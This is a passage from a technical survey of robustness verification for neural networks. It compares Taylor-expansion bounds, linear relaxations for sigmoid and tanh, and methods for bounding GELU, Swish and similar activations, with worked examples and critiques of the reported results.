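The first two terms require only an ordinary evaluation of the network and its gradient, but γ is hard to compute. For an l∞ ball, the last term also grows by a factor of n, the number of inputs, because the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the faces.

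For a network with one hidden layer, Sharifi and Fazlyab bound the whole Hessian matrix by summing a term for each neuron. The resulting remainder is the sum of the neurons' Lagrange remainders, each weighted by that neuron's effect on the output. These remainders all depend on the same input, which is an advantage over RobustVerifier's lines, where each neuron gets its own worst-case constant even if no single input produces all the worst cases together.

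In deeper networks, the method bounds only the Hessian's norm. Each layer contributes a product of three factors to this bound: the square of the greatest rate at which its pre-activations can change with the input, the largest second derivative of its activations, and the greatest effect of its neurons on the output. Bounding the second derivatives requires pre-activation intervals, which can come from interval arithmetic or CROWN.

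The rates of change are Lipschitz constants, limits on how much a function can change per unit of distance. Multiplying the norms of all the layers is a simple way to get a constant, but the result is loose. Sharifi and Fazlyab tighten it by splitting each activation into a straight line, with half the activation's maximum slope, and a leftover part. The straight parts of successive layers combine into ordinary matrix products, in which positive and negative weights can cancel. The leftover parts still require multiplying norms, but their slopes are at most half the activation's maximum. In a two-layer example, this lowers the constant from 6.22 to 6.09, and the best possible split gives 5.96.

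In the main test, a network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons steers a simulated quadrotor. The verifier splits the input region until the bounds are within a chosen tolerance of the true maximum. With a tolerance of 0.01, the gradient-based bound needed 0.93 million pieces and 386 seconds, while a bound that used only a Lipschitz constant needed 4.89 million pieces and 679 seconds.

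Sharifi and Fazlyab also used CROWN's bounds in their splitting procedure on a much smaller controller with 20 hidden neurons. For one time step, CROWN's bound was tight enough on the whole region without splitting, while the gradient-based bound needed the region split into 3.5 pieces on average. CROWN still took 3.3 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the gradient-based bound. With so few neurons, this difference probably comes more from software overhead than from the arithmetic.

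The method's running time also increased steeply with depth. On randomly initialised tanh networks with one, two and three hidden layers, it took 0.05, 1.9 and 47.5 seconds. An earlier method that expands each neuron separately took 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13 seconds, although its output sets were looser on the deeper networks.

### Adding the second-order term

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) adds the second-order term. Its tool, HiTaB, computes the Hessian at the centre x₀ and builds up, layer by layer, a constant K that bounds how fast the Hessian can change. The remainder is then at most K‖x − x₀‖³/6, so halving the region's radius divides this bound by eight.

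Finding the exact maximum of the resulting expression is difficult, because it again includes a quadratic that can bend both ways. HiTaB therefore maximises each term separately and adds the results:

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + ε‖∇f(x₀)‖₂ + λε²/2 + Kε³/6.

Here λ is the larger of zero and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the function's greatest upward curvature in any direction. This bound is at least as tight as the first-order one when ε is at most 3(γ − λ)/K. HiTaB also computes the first-order and simple Lipschitz bounds, which add almost no computation, and keeps the lowest of the three.

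A single sigmoid shows what the separation loses. The following table gives upper bounds on σ(y) for an expansion at y = 1, with derivative limits that hold for all y (0.25 for the slope, 0.0962 for the second derivative and 0.125 for the third):

| Bound | On [0, 2] | Excess | On [0.5, 1.5] | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.981 | 0.100 | 0.856 | 0.038 |
| First order | 0.976 | 0.095 | 0.841 | 0.024 |
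| Second order, terms maximised separately | 0.949 | 0.068 | 0.832 | 0.014 |
| Second order, terms maximised together | 0.903 | 0.022 | 0.821 | 0.003 |
| True maximum | 0.881 | – | 0.818 | – |

The sigmoid bends downwards at y = 1, which should lower the bound at the right end, but maximising the quadratic term separately sets it to zero. Halving the interval therefore divides the excess by 4.7, compared with 7.3 when the terms stay together. For very small regions, these factors approach 4 and 8. So HiTaB's closed formula generally keeps an error proportional to the square of the region's size, even though its remainder is cubic. Entesari and Fazlyab tried tighter numerical methods and found the gains modest for the extra computation.

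They tested HiTaB on the same kind of quadrotor controller, against Sharifi and Fazlyab's first-order bound:

| Tolerance | Bound | Pieces | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | First order | 908,000 | 320 |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 120,000 | 109 |
| 0.001 | First order | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 435,000 | 531 |

At the looser tolerance, HiTaB needed less than a seventh of the pieces and about a third of the time. At the tighter tolerance, it needed about a quarter of the pieces but saved only 4% of the time, which is less than the variation between runs. Each piece took roughly three times as long because HiTaB computes a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue for each one. With six inputs the Hessian has 36 entries, but for an MNIST image it would have more than 600,000. Entesari and Fazlyab note that a program can estimate the eigenvalue without writing out the matrix, but writing it out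 was faster in their tests.

### Expanding the system around the network

In control problems, the network may be only one part of the function that needs bounds. For example, checking a neural control barrier function requires bounds on the product of the network's gradient and the system's dynamics, the equations that describe how the state changes. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses a Taylor expansion for the dynamics and CROWN-style linear bounds for the network.

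The method expands the dynamics to first order and encloses the remainder with the Lagrange bound. One of its test systems contains the term −x₂². Expanding this term at the centre c of an interval of width w leaves a remainder of −(x₂ − c)², which lies between −w²/4 and 0. The tangent is therefore the upper line, as it is for the sigmoid on a concave interval.

The gradient and the dynamics now each have linear bounds, but their product is not linear. A McCormick relaxation replaces it with linear expressions. If a is at least a₁ and b is at least b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

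ab ≥ a₁b + ab₁ − a₁b₁.

The upper limits on a and b give a second lower bound in the same way, and the method averages the two bounds. If the result is inconclusive, the method splits the region and repeats the calculation, handling many regions at once on a graphics processor.

The study checked six barrier functions with tanh activations and certified all of them. On two, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, a solver that handles the nonlinear formulas directly, took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On two others, including a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, the new method took 25 and 145 seconds and dReal timed out. The slowest case, a network with only two hidden layers of 64 neurons, needed three million regions and took 36 minutes. The number of regions can therefore affect running time more than the size of the network does.

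The printed rule for tanh on intervals that cross zero is not sound. It uses the tangent at l as the lower line and the tangent at u as the upper line. On [−0.1, 3], the lower line reaches 2.97 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.995. DeepZ's rule avoids this error. The certificates are valid only if the program used a sound rule instead of the printed one, or if the error did not occur on any interval in the tests.

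## Why the smallest area does not always give the best certificate

VeriNet's lines leave the smallest possible area on every interval, but on sigmoid networks it often certifies only the second-largest radius. As with ReLU, a smaller area can give a worse bound, and for S-shaped functions this can affect both lines.

### Rival criteria

Two lines are easy to compare if one is closer to the curve at every point of the interval. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Two Approximations*, prove that lines that are closer everywhere also give later layers intervals that are at least as narrow. But most candidate lines cross each other, so each is closer in some places, and a method needs another criterion to choose between them:

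- VeriNet minimises the area between the line and the curve, which means fitting the curve as closely as possible at the midpoint of the interval.
- DeepCert pairs the secant with the tangent parallel to it where it can, which minimises the largest vertical gap between the two lines.
- NeWise requires the lower line to meet the curve at l and the upper line to meet it at u. The lines then never go below σ(l) or above σ(u), so they do not widen the neuron's output interval.
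- Network-wise tightness ignores the fit to individual neurons and judges lines only by the bounds they give on the network's output.

The last two criteria come from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, which introduced the tool NeWise. (Zhaodi Zhang led this work, and Huan Zhang led the CROWN paper.)

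Many lines meet NeWise's condition, so the tool uses the one with the least area. The upper line is the secant if that is valid and otherwise the tangent at u. The lower line is likewise the secant or the tangent at l. These lines match DeepPoly's except on crossing intervals that are not symmetric about zero. NeWise's lines fit the curve loosely. For the sigmoid between −2 and 3, they enclose an area of 2.29, compared with 0.53 for VeriNet's.

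### A network where the looser lines win

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which the looser lines prove robustness and the least-area lines do not. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. The two hidden neurons are sigmoids with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both run from −2 to 2. The lines and ranges in the paper correspond to the margin

y = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂).

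The least-area lines are the endpoint tangents 0.204z + 0.527 and 0.204z + 0.472, which bound y between −0.079 and 6.073. The proof fails because the lower bound is negative. NeWise's lines, the tangents at −2 and 2, enclose six times as much area, but they bound y between 0.177 and 5.817, so the proof succeeds.

Let the lower line for the first neuron be az₁ + b and the upper line for the second be cz₂ + d. Substituting them gives a linear function of the inputs, with coefficients 7a − c on x₁ and 7a + c on x₂. Both coefficients are positive for all the lines considered here, so the function is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = −1. There, z₁ is −2, the lower end of its interval, and z₂ is 0, the middle of its interval. The lower bound on y is therefore seven times the height of the first line at −2 minus the height of the second line at 0, regardless of how well the lines fit elsewhere.

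| Lines | Lower line at z₁ = −2 | Upper line at z₂ = 0 | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least area | 0.065 | 0.527 | −0.075 |
| Horizontal (interval arithmetic) | 0.119 | 0.881 | −0.046 |
| Tangents at the endpoints | 0.119 | 0.671 | 0.164 |
| Endpoint tangent rule for z₂ only | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.307 |
| True values | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.334 |

(The published limits differ slightly because the paper cuts the slopes and intercepts to three decimals.)

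Least-area lines fit well in the middle, which helps the second neuron, but they are 0.055 too low at the end, and the coefficient 7 multiplies this error. Even interval arithmetic gives a better bound. The fourth row gives the best bound, using the tangent at −2 for the first neuron and the least-area line for the second. No pair of lines can improve on it, because no valid lower line is above the curve at −2 and no valid upper line is below 0.527 at 0. Zhang and colleagues find the same bound by gradient search.

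The result depends on the size of the first coefficient relative to the second. If the first coefficient is w instead of 7, the tangents at the endpoints give the better bound when w is above 2.6, and the least-area lines do when it is below. The true margin is positive for every w above 4.2. The mixed choice proves this from w = 4.4, the tangents at the endpoints from 5.6, and the least-area lines only from 8.2. As with ReLU, the best line depends on more than l and u.

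A second example in the paper, with arctan neurons, keeps the upper lines fixed and changes only the lower ones. The closer-fitting lower lines bound the margin between −2.614 and −1.572, while the looser ones raise the lower bound to −2.496 and leave the upper bound unchanged.

### Three rules on 20 networks

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier on 20 public sigmoid networks with 160 to 17,110 neurons. The networks were for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and the certified l∞ radius was averaged over 100 images for each network. They programmed all the rules in one framework, so they compared the lines, not the original tools.

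VeriNet had the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven. The margins were tiny, never more than 3% and usually less than 1%:

| Network | DeepCert | VeriNet | RobustVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers × 50 neurons | 0.0076 | 0.0077 | 0.0065 |
| MNIST, 6 layers × 500 neurons | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 8-layer convolutional | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.0685 |
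| Fashion-MNIST, 6-layer convolutional | 0.0695 | 0.0691 | 0.0627 |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 0.0224 | 0.0223 | 0.0212 |

In the first row, VeriNet leads by about a fortieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. This comparison can't establish which of the two rules is better, but it shows that minimising the area has no consistent advantage over parallel tangents.

Area matters when the difference is large. RobustVerifier's parallel Taylor lines enclose about three times as much area as VeriNet's on an interval such as −2 to 3, and RobustVerifier came last on all 20 networks. On the deepest MNIST network, its radius was 22% smaller than VeriNet's. Area is not a reliable guide when the candidates have similar areas or when one coefficient is much larger than the others, as in the small example.

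Zhang and colleagues also recorded the intervals of the hidden neurons in two networks with five hidden layers. VeriNet's intervals became narrower than DeepCert's from layer to layer on the network where VeriNet certified the larger radius, and wider on the other network. The small differences therefore build up toward the output, and which tool ends up with the narrower intervals depends on the weights.

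### Why the best lines are hard to find

A choice of lines is network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any output. A tighter choice therefore certifies everything that a looser one does, but the tightest choice is hard to find.

With one hidden layer, a gradient search can find the best bound. The pre-activation intervals are exact and don't depend on the lines. For any fixed input, the substituted expression is linear in the slopes and intercepts, and the bound is its minimum over all inputs. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so it has no lesser peaks where the search could get stuck. Restricting the search to valid lines doesn't create any, because the average of two valid lower lines is also a valid lower line. On an MNIST network with 50 hidden sigmoids, such a search raised the average radius from VeriNet's 0.0279 to 0.0357,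 and the time per image from 0.03 to 0.33 seconds.

With a second hidden layer, the problem is no longer convex, for two reasons. Backward substitution multiplies the slopes in one layer by the slopes in the next, and a product of two variables is neither convex nor concave. The lines in the first layer also determine the intervals in the second, and therefore which lines are valid there. As a result, the search can stop at a local optimum. Lyu and colleagues had already shown that the problem is non-convex even when the aim is only to find the tightest interval for a single later neuron.

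### The theorem for non-negative weights

Zhang and colleagues prove that NeWise's lines are network-wise tightest on one class of networks with any number of layers. In these networks, all the first-layer weights on a given input have the same sign, and all the weights in later layers are non-negative.

Raising an input then moves every neuron in the network in the same direction. If the inputs range over a box, one corner gives every neuron its lowest value at once, and the opposite corner gives every neuron its highest value. At the first corner, each neuron's pre-activation is l, where NeWise's lower line equals the curve. The lines therefore add no error, and the lower limit passed to the next layer is exact. The same holds at each later layer, so the lower bound on every output score is exact and no other lines can improve on it. The upper bound works the same way at the opposite corner.

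If the negative weights in the small example become positive, the output range is 1.430 to 10.570. These limits are 12σ(−2) and 12σ(2), the exact minimum and maximum.

The proof requires only that the lines meet the curve at the relevant endpoint and that their slopes are not negative. DeepPoly's lines and the horizontal lines of interval arithmetic also meet both conditions. On these networks, all three methods therefore give the same exact range for each score, which one could also find by running the network on the two corners. The theorem is correct, but it covers a case where sloping lines are unnecessary.

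The theorem also treats each score separately. The paper's robustness test checks whether the lowest score of the predicted class exceeds the highest score of a rival, although these two scores occur at opposite corners of the input region. On the two-pixel classifier, which has only positive weights, this test certifies only a third of the true radius. Bounding the margin between the two scores directly avoids this loss but produces negative coefficients, which the theorem does not cover.

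### How NeWise performed

NeWise certified a larger average radius than DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier on all 89 of the tested networks with non-negative weights, as the theorem predicts. The median gain over the best of the three was 15% on the sigmoid networks and 18% on the tanh networks. The experiments did not include DeepPoly or interval arithmetic, which should have tied with NeWise. Restricting the weights can make a network less accurate. These networks classified about 90% of MNIST images correctly, but only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues say such networks are useful for malware and spam detection.

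Most networks have weights of both signs. Among the 20 public networks, NeWise had the largest radius on all 11 convolutional ones, beating the best rival by a median of 5% and by 35% on the deepest MNIST network (0.1191 against 0.0882). On all nine fully connected networks, its radius was 7% to 12% smaller than the best rival's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are closer to monotone because their neurons share weights, but they did not test this.

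### DualApp: lines fitted to sampled values

The proven interval [l, u] is usually wider than the range of values that a neuron takes, and a line's close fit at u doesn't help if no input reaches u. DualApp, a tool by Xue and colleagues, estimates the true range by running the network on 1,000 random inputs from the ball and recording each neuron's lowest and highest pre-activation. This sampled interval always lies within the true range, which lies within [l, u].

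For the upper line, DualApp uses the secant if it is valid on [l, u]. Otherwise, it tries the tangent at the top of the sampled interval and checks whether it is valid on all of [l, u]. If not, it falls back on the endpoint tangent. The lower line follows the mirrored rule. Samples can't make the result unsound, because they only suggest a line and the check uses the proven interval. (The printed fallback for the upper line passes through the curve at the bottom of the sampled interval. To be sound, it must pass through the curve at l, as its mirror image for the lower line does at u.)

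Suppose a sigmoid's proven interval runs from −2 to 3, but the samples only run from −1 to 1.5. The upper lines then have these heights:

| Upper line | At 0.25, the middle of the samples | At 1.5, the top of the samples | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 0.578 | 0.833 | 1.139 |
| NeWise | 0.828 | 0.885 | 0.953 |
| DualApp | 0.631 | 0.818 | 1.041 |
| The sigmoid | 0.562 | 0.818 | 0.953 |

DualApp's line is exact at the highest value the samples reached. It is far closer to the curve than NeWise's line everywhere except near 3. VeriNet's line is still the best in the middle.

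Random sampling finds only a small part of the range when a neuron has many inputs. For a neuron that adds 784 pixels with equal weights, 1,000 random images typically reach only 7% of the way from the centre of the interval to its ends, because the random changes mostly cancel. DualApp's tangents then touch the curve close to the value the original image produces.

Xue and colleagues also tried a second method, which moves the original image one step in the direction that raises or lowers a neuron's value. This method is slower because it needs a gradient for every neuron. On a network with one hidden layer, a full step of ε reaches the true ends of each interval and gives NeWise's lines. But the certified radius was largest with a step of about 0.45ε, which puts the touching points less than halfway to the ends. A better estimate of the range therefore does not necessarily give better lines.

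DualApp had the largest average radius on all 16 sigmoid networks in the main comparison with NeWise, DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier. The median gain over the best of these was 2.3%. The only large gain, 19% on the deepest MNIST network, is doubtful. Xue and colleagues give NeWise's radius there as 0.0956 and DualApp's as 0.1141, but the NeWise paper reports 0.1191 for its own tool, which would put NeWise ahead of DualApp. The two papers agree on the other three tools for this network, so the discrepancy probably comes from a difference in how NeWise was run.

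The sampling also takes time. On most of the networks, DualApp took 3 to 17 times as long as the others, for example 14.7 seconds per image instead of 1.0 on a four-layer MNIST network. Choosing the lines is still quick once the samples exist, but the lines no longer depend only on l and u.

### Ti-Lin: lines fitted to the original image

Ti-Lin, a tool from *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022), needs only one extra number per neuron, the pre-activation m that the unperturbed image produces. One run of the network on that image gives m for every neuron.

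The rule for S-shaped functions is VeriNet's with m in place of the midpoint. If m is zero or more, the upper line is the tangent at m if valid, and otherwise the endpoint tangent through the curve at l or the secant. The lower line is the secant if valid, and otherwise the endpoint tangent through the curve at u. If m is negative, the two lines swap roles. By the same argument as for VeriNet, no valid line is closer to the curve at m.

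For example, let a sigmoid's input interval run from −1 to 4 and let m be 0.8. VeriNet's upper line touches the curve at the midpoint, 1.5, and has height 0.713 at 0.8. Ti-Lin's upper line touches the curve at 0.8, where its height is 0.690. Ti-Lin's line leaves more area between itself and the curve, 0.49 instead of 0.38, because it is looser towards the right end.

The two rules are identical in the first hidden layer because the pre-activation there is a weighted sum of the inputs and the ball is symmetric around the image, so m is the midpoint of the interval. The rules can differ only from the second hidden layer onwards, where intervals can extend further on one side of m than on the other.

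This helps explain why Ti-Lin's gains are small. Xiao and colleagues tested 35 convolutional networks in three norms, with ten images each. Ti-Lin's average radius exceeded the better of VeriNet's and DeepCert's by at most 1.7%, from 0.02046 to 0.02081 on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with sigmoid activations. They report that Ti-Lin outperformed both tools in 93.33% of the CIFAR-10 comparisons (42 out of 45), but in 27 of those its radius equalled the better of the other two to five decimal places. Ti-Lin took about as long as the other rules.

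On the six-layer MNIST networks, VeriNet's radii were 7% to 16% smaller than DeepCert's for all three activation functions. The two tools were within 2% of each other everywhere else, so the larger gap may be due to a problem in that test.

Ti-Lin certified a larger radius than NeWise in 99 of 105 cases, and all six exceptions were sigmoid networks with l∞ perturbations. NeWise's own tests on mixed weights used only this combination, which suits it best. On a four-layer MNIST network with tanh activations, NeWise certified an l∞ radius of 0.0090, compared with 0.0101 for VeriNet, so NeWise's success on convolutional networks does not extend to tanh.

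Xiao and colleagues suggest that sigmoid networks tend to learn non-negative weights because sigmoid outputs are never negative. If so, the signs of the weights probably also help explain why the norm matters. An l∞ attack can change every pixel by the full perturbation radius, so when most weights are positive, it can push many neurons towards the ends of their intervals at once. An l₁ or l₂ attack that pushes one neuron to its end leaves others nearer the middle, where NeWise's lines are loose.

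### What the reported percentages measure

The headline gains in these papers are much larger than the typical ones because they use different measures or weaker rivals:

| Reported gain | What it measures | Gain in average radius over the best rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| NeWise, 251% | Standard deviation of the radii, against DeepCert on one non-negative tanh network | 141% on that network |
| NeWise, 122% | Standard deviation of the radii, against RobustVerifier on one convolutional network | 35% on that network |
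| DualApp, 66.53% | Average radius, against RobustVerifier on the same convolutional network | 19%, if the NeWise figure is right |
| DualApp, 10.64% | Average radius, over four rivals and 16 networks | 3.4% on average |
| Ti-Lin, 63.70% | Average l₁ radius, against NeWise on one tanh network | 0.6% on that network |

The introduction to the NeWise paper describes both of its figures as improvements to certified lower bounds, although the standard deviation measures how much the radius varies between images. Zhang and colleagues regard a larger standard deviation as a sign that a method is more sensitive to the image, but it certifies nothing by itself. In the same two comparisons, the average radius rose by 171% and 74%.

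The comparisons are not fully independent, since Yiting Wu and Min Zhang co-wrote DeepCert, NeWise and DualApp. Each team also programmed its rivals' rules. This keeps the rest of the verifier the same, but a mistake in the code for one rule can make another look better than it is.

DualApp's largest percentage gains, 100% to 1,000% in the abstract, come from a different kind of test, which fixes ε and counts how many images each tool certifies. The test compared DualApp with α,β-CROWN and ERAN, a verifier that includes DeepPoly. Such percentages depend heavily on ε. Suppose one tool's radii for 100 images are spread evenly between 0.04 and 0.06, and another tool's are all 5% larger. At ε = 0.05, the first tool certifies 50 images and the second about 62, a gain of 24%. At ε = 0.0594, they certify 3 and 17, a gain of 467%, although the second tool's radii are still only 5% larger.

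The published results follow this pattern. On one sigmoid network for MNIST, DualApp's gain over α,β-CROWN was 12.79% at ε = 0.04 and 244.44% at ε = 0.06. The largest gain in the paper is 5,600% over ERAN, on a tanh network for CIFAR-10. Since there were 100 test images, ERAN must have certified one and DualApp 57.

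## GELU, Swish and other functions without ready-made bounds

Many current networks use activation functions that are neither piecewise linear nor S-shaped. Swish multiplies its input y by the sigmoid σ(y). GELU multiplies y by the probability that a standard normal variable is below y, and Mish multiplies it by tanh(ln(1 + eʸ)). All three look like a smoothed ReLU with a shallow dip below zero. GPT and BERT use GELU, and LLaMA uses variants of Swish.

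### Why the S-shaped rules fail

The rules for sigmoid and tanh assume an increasing function with one inflection point, but Swish has neither property. As y increases from −∞, Swish falls from 0 to a minimum of −0.278 at y = −1.28 and then rises. It is convex between −2.40 and 2.40 and concave outside that interval. GELU follows the same pattern, with inflection points at ±1.41.

Even interval arithmetic needs changing for Swish, because the function's lowest value on an interval is not always at an endpoint. Between −2 and 0, Swish starts at −0.238 and ends at 0 but dips to −0.278 in between, so a horizontal line at −0.238 is not a lower bound.

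DeepZ's rule fails too, because it assumes that the slope is smallest at one end of the interval. Between −4 and 4, the smaller endpoint slope of Swish is −0.053, but the curve falls more steeply than that before it reaches its minimum. A line from the left end with slope −0.053 is therefore not a lower bound, since it is 0.043 above the curve at y = −2.4.

On an interval with no inflection point, the secant and the midpoint tangent still work. Intervals that contain inflection points need a separate case for each combination of those points, along with a proof that the lines are sound. Every new function requires this work again. For the functions of one variable that both tools support, Kern and colleagues count 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that tunes slopes by gradient search, and 154 in their own method.

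### Decomposition

A verifier can bound a function without a new rule by breaking the function into simpler operations and bounding each one. The library auto_LiRPA, on which α,β-CROWN is built, does this. The resulting bounds are sound because each step is sound, but they can be very loose.

Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, give an example for Swish between −1.5 and 5.5. Let z be the output of the sigmoid. The library first bounds it by

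0.11y + 0.35 ≤ z ≤ 0.22y + 0.51,

with numerical limits of 0.18 and 0.99. It then bounds the product yz with a McCormick relaxation, which uses the lower limits on y and z to give

yz ≥ 0.18y − 1.5z + 0.27.

The coefficient on z is negative, so we substitute the upper line for z, and the lower line for Swish becomes −0.15y − 0.495. This line slopes downwards while Swish rises. At the right end, the line's value is −1.32 and Swish's is 5.48.

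The upper line, 0.825y + 0.96, is almost exactly the secant, which is the best possible choice. The two lines enclose an area of 23.8, compared with 5.9 for the best pair. Using the second McCormick lower bound, which takes the upper limits on y and z, only reduces the area to 20.6.

The looseness again comes from the dependency problem. The lines around the sigmoid preserve only part of the relationship between y and z, so the relaxation allows z to be near 0.18 when y is 5.5, although the true value is above 0.99.

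Decomposition also makes the network deeper, so backward substitution must pass through more operations. Mish, for example, decomposes into an exponential, a logarithm, a tanh and a product. In Kern and colleagues' tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, α-CROWN computed its initial bounds in 14.5 seconds for a Swish network and 451 seconds for a Mish network of the same size.

### Synthesising lines for the whole function

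LinSyn treats the activation function as a single unit and builds its bounding lines in three steps. It first samples the function at evenly spaced points and solves a small linear program for the line with the least area under it that is on or above all the samples. A local search then looks for the input where the function rises furthest above this line, and LinSyn raises the line by that amount. Finally, the solver dReal tries to prove that no input in the interval violates the bound. If dReal can't, LinSyn raises the line by another millionth and tries again.

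Paulsen and Wang illustrate the first step with the sigmoid between −1 and 3.5, sampled at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The lowest line above these four points is 0.204y + 0.511, which passes through the middle two. (The solution printed in the paper, 0.104y + 0.649, is below the curve at 1.5, violating a constraint.) Between the middle two samples, the curve rises up to 0.016 above the line. Raising the line to 0.204y + 0.527 leaves an area of 0.305 between it and the curve, which is within 9% of the 0.281 for the best line, the midpoint tangent.

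On an MNIST network with Swish activations, LinSyn certified 76% of the correctly classified images, while auto_LiRPA's decomposition certified 34%. With GELU, LinSyn certified 72% and auto_LiRPA certified 1%. LinSyn usually takes less than a hundredth of a second per neuron, but a network has thousands of neurons, so the Swish test took 796 seconds with LinSyn and 15 seconds with auto_LiRPA.

SOL, which Biktairov and Deshmukh published in 2023, also constructs lines while the verifier runs. It ensures soundness with a Lipschitz constant instead of calling a solver. If a function's slope never exceeds 1.1 in absolute value, then between two samples of equal value 0.01 apart, the function can't rise more than 0.0055 above them. Kern and colleagues describe SOL's lines as close to optimal. In their comparison, the numbers of images that SOL and LinSyn certify differ by at most one on each of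 the six networks that both tools support.

### Preparing the lines in advance

An example-guided method by the same researchers as LinSyn does the slow computation in advance. It sorts intervals into boxes, such as all those with l between −9 and −8 and u between −1 and 0. For each box and each side of the curve, it stores either the secant or a tangent as a template. For a tangent, a small machine-learning model trained on examples of good lines predicts the touching point from l and u. An optimiser then bounds the worst violation over the whole box, and the method shifts every line in the box by that amount.

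At run time, the verifier only looks up the box and evaluates the template, which takes constant time. But if the template fits one interval badly, the lines shift and become looser for every interval in the same box. Kern and colleagues show cases for Mish where this shift, or a poorly predicted touching point, made the upper line much too high. The prepared templates also cover only intervals between −10 and 10, and outside this range the tool uses cruder bounds.

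### An automated search for tangent points

In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) choose lines by the resulting output bound instead of the area, though only for sigmoid and tanh. Every neuron's touching point starts at the same value, s, and the program repeatedly multiplies it by a factor, ψ, until the line is valid. These two numbers therefore control thousands of lines. A general-purpose tuning tool called SMAC selects them separately for each image by trying 150 combinations, each of which requires a new bound on the whole network.

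The average lower bound on the margin improved by 25% over 16 combinations of network and perturbation size. One combination's 184% gain accounts for much of this, and the median gain is 12%. These percentages are relative to the size of the new bound. The 184% gain raised the bound from −15.6 to −5.5, which removes 65% of the original shortfall. All but one of the average bounds stayed below zero after tuning, so the number of certificates rose only from 252 to 260 in 1,600 attempts. The baseline for the sigmoid networks already included α-CROWN's slope tuning, which makes those gains harder to achieve.

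### SLiR: choosing the slope first

LinSyn and SOL must establish soundness again for every new line, so they are impractical for a gradient search, which adjusts the lines many times. SLiR, by Kern and colleagues, solves this by choosing the slope first and then computing the offset that makes the line sound.

Let f be the activation function and a any slope. The upper line is ay + b, where

b = max of f(y) − ay over all y in [l, u].

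The upper line ay + b is never below f(y) on the interval because b is the maximum of f(y) − ay there. The line touches the curve where that maximum occurs, so shifting it down would make it invalid. The lower bound uses the minimum instead. Every slope gives a sound bound when the intercept is chosen this way, so a search can change the slope freely.

If f is differentiable, the maximum and minimum are at l, at u, or at a critical point, where f′(y) = a, as with the Taylor remainder. If a formula gives the critical points, computing the offset takes only a few evaluations of f.

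For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh²(y). Setting it equal to a and writing t for tanh(y) gives t² = 1 − a, so t = ±√(1 − a). The critical points are therefore

y = ±artanh(√(1 − a)), where artanh(t) = ½ ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)).

Take the interval from −2 to 3 and a slope of 0.36. Then t = ±0.8 and y = ±1.099. The values of tanh(y) − 0.36y are:

| y | −2 | −1.099 | 1.099 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(y) − 0.36y | −0.244 | −0.4045 | 0.4045 | −0.085 |

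The lines are 0.36y + 0.4045 and 0.36y − 0.4045. The main text of the paper prints arctan instead of artanh, though the appendix has the correct function. With arctan, the critical points would be ±0.675 and the upper offset would be 0.345, so the upper line would be 0.059 below the curve at y = 1.099.

The method also works for functions that are not monotone. HardSwish, an approximation of Swish that takes less computation, is 0 below −3, y above 3, and y(y + 3)/6 in between. Its slope in the middle part is (2y + 3)/6, so the critical point for a line of slope a is y = 3a − 1.5. On the interval from −4 to 4 with a slope of 0.5, the critical point is 0. HardSwish(y) − 0.5y has its smallest value, 0, at that point and its largest, 2, at both ends of the interval. The lower and upper bounds are therefore 0.5y and 0.5y + 2.

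### An envelope when no formula exists

Swish, GELU and Mish have no simple formula for the points where the curve has a chosen slope. SLiR replaces each function with two piecewise-linear functions, one above the curve and one below, and computes the offsets from them.

SLiR first approximates the curve with chords, making each one as long as possible while keeping the error at about 0.0001. Near zero, where the second derivative of Swish is 0.5, a chord can be about 0.04 wide. SLiR then shifts each chord up far enough to be a sound upper bound on its segment, and down for the lower bound. Neighbouring chords may shift by different amounts, so the envelope can have small jumps, which do not affect soundness.

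Piyavskii's method computes the shifts using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can rise from each sampled point. This gives a tent-shaped upper bound between neighbouring samples. The method samples the function under the highest peak, which splits that tent into two lower ones, and repeats until the bound is within 0.0001 of the function. If it reaches a limit of 1,000 steps first, it returns the current bound, which is still sound.

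Kern and colleagues tighten these tents in two ways. They use different Lipschitz constants on different parts of the curve, and they apply the constant to f itself instead of to f minus the chord's slope times y. Suppose the slope of f lies between −1.1 and 1.1 and the chord has slope 1. The usual calculation adds 1.1 and 1 and allows the difference to rise or fall at a rate of up to 2.1, but the slope of the difference actually lies between −2.1 and 0.1.

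Before searching for slopes, SLiR builds the envelope once for each layer, over a range wide enough for all the layer's neurons. On each segment, the envelope minus ay is a straight line, so its maximum is at one end. Finding an offset only requires checking one end of each segment that overlaps [l, u].

### Which slopes are worth trying

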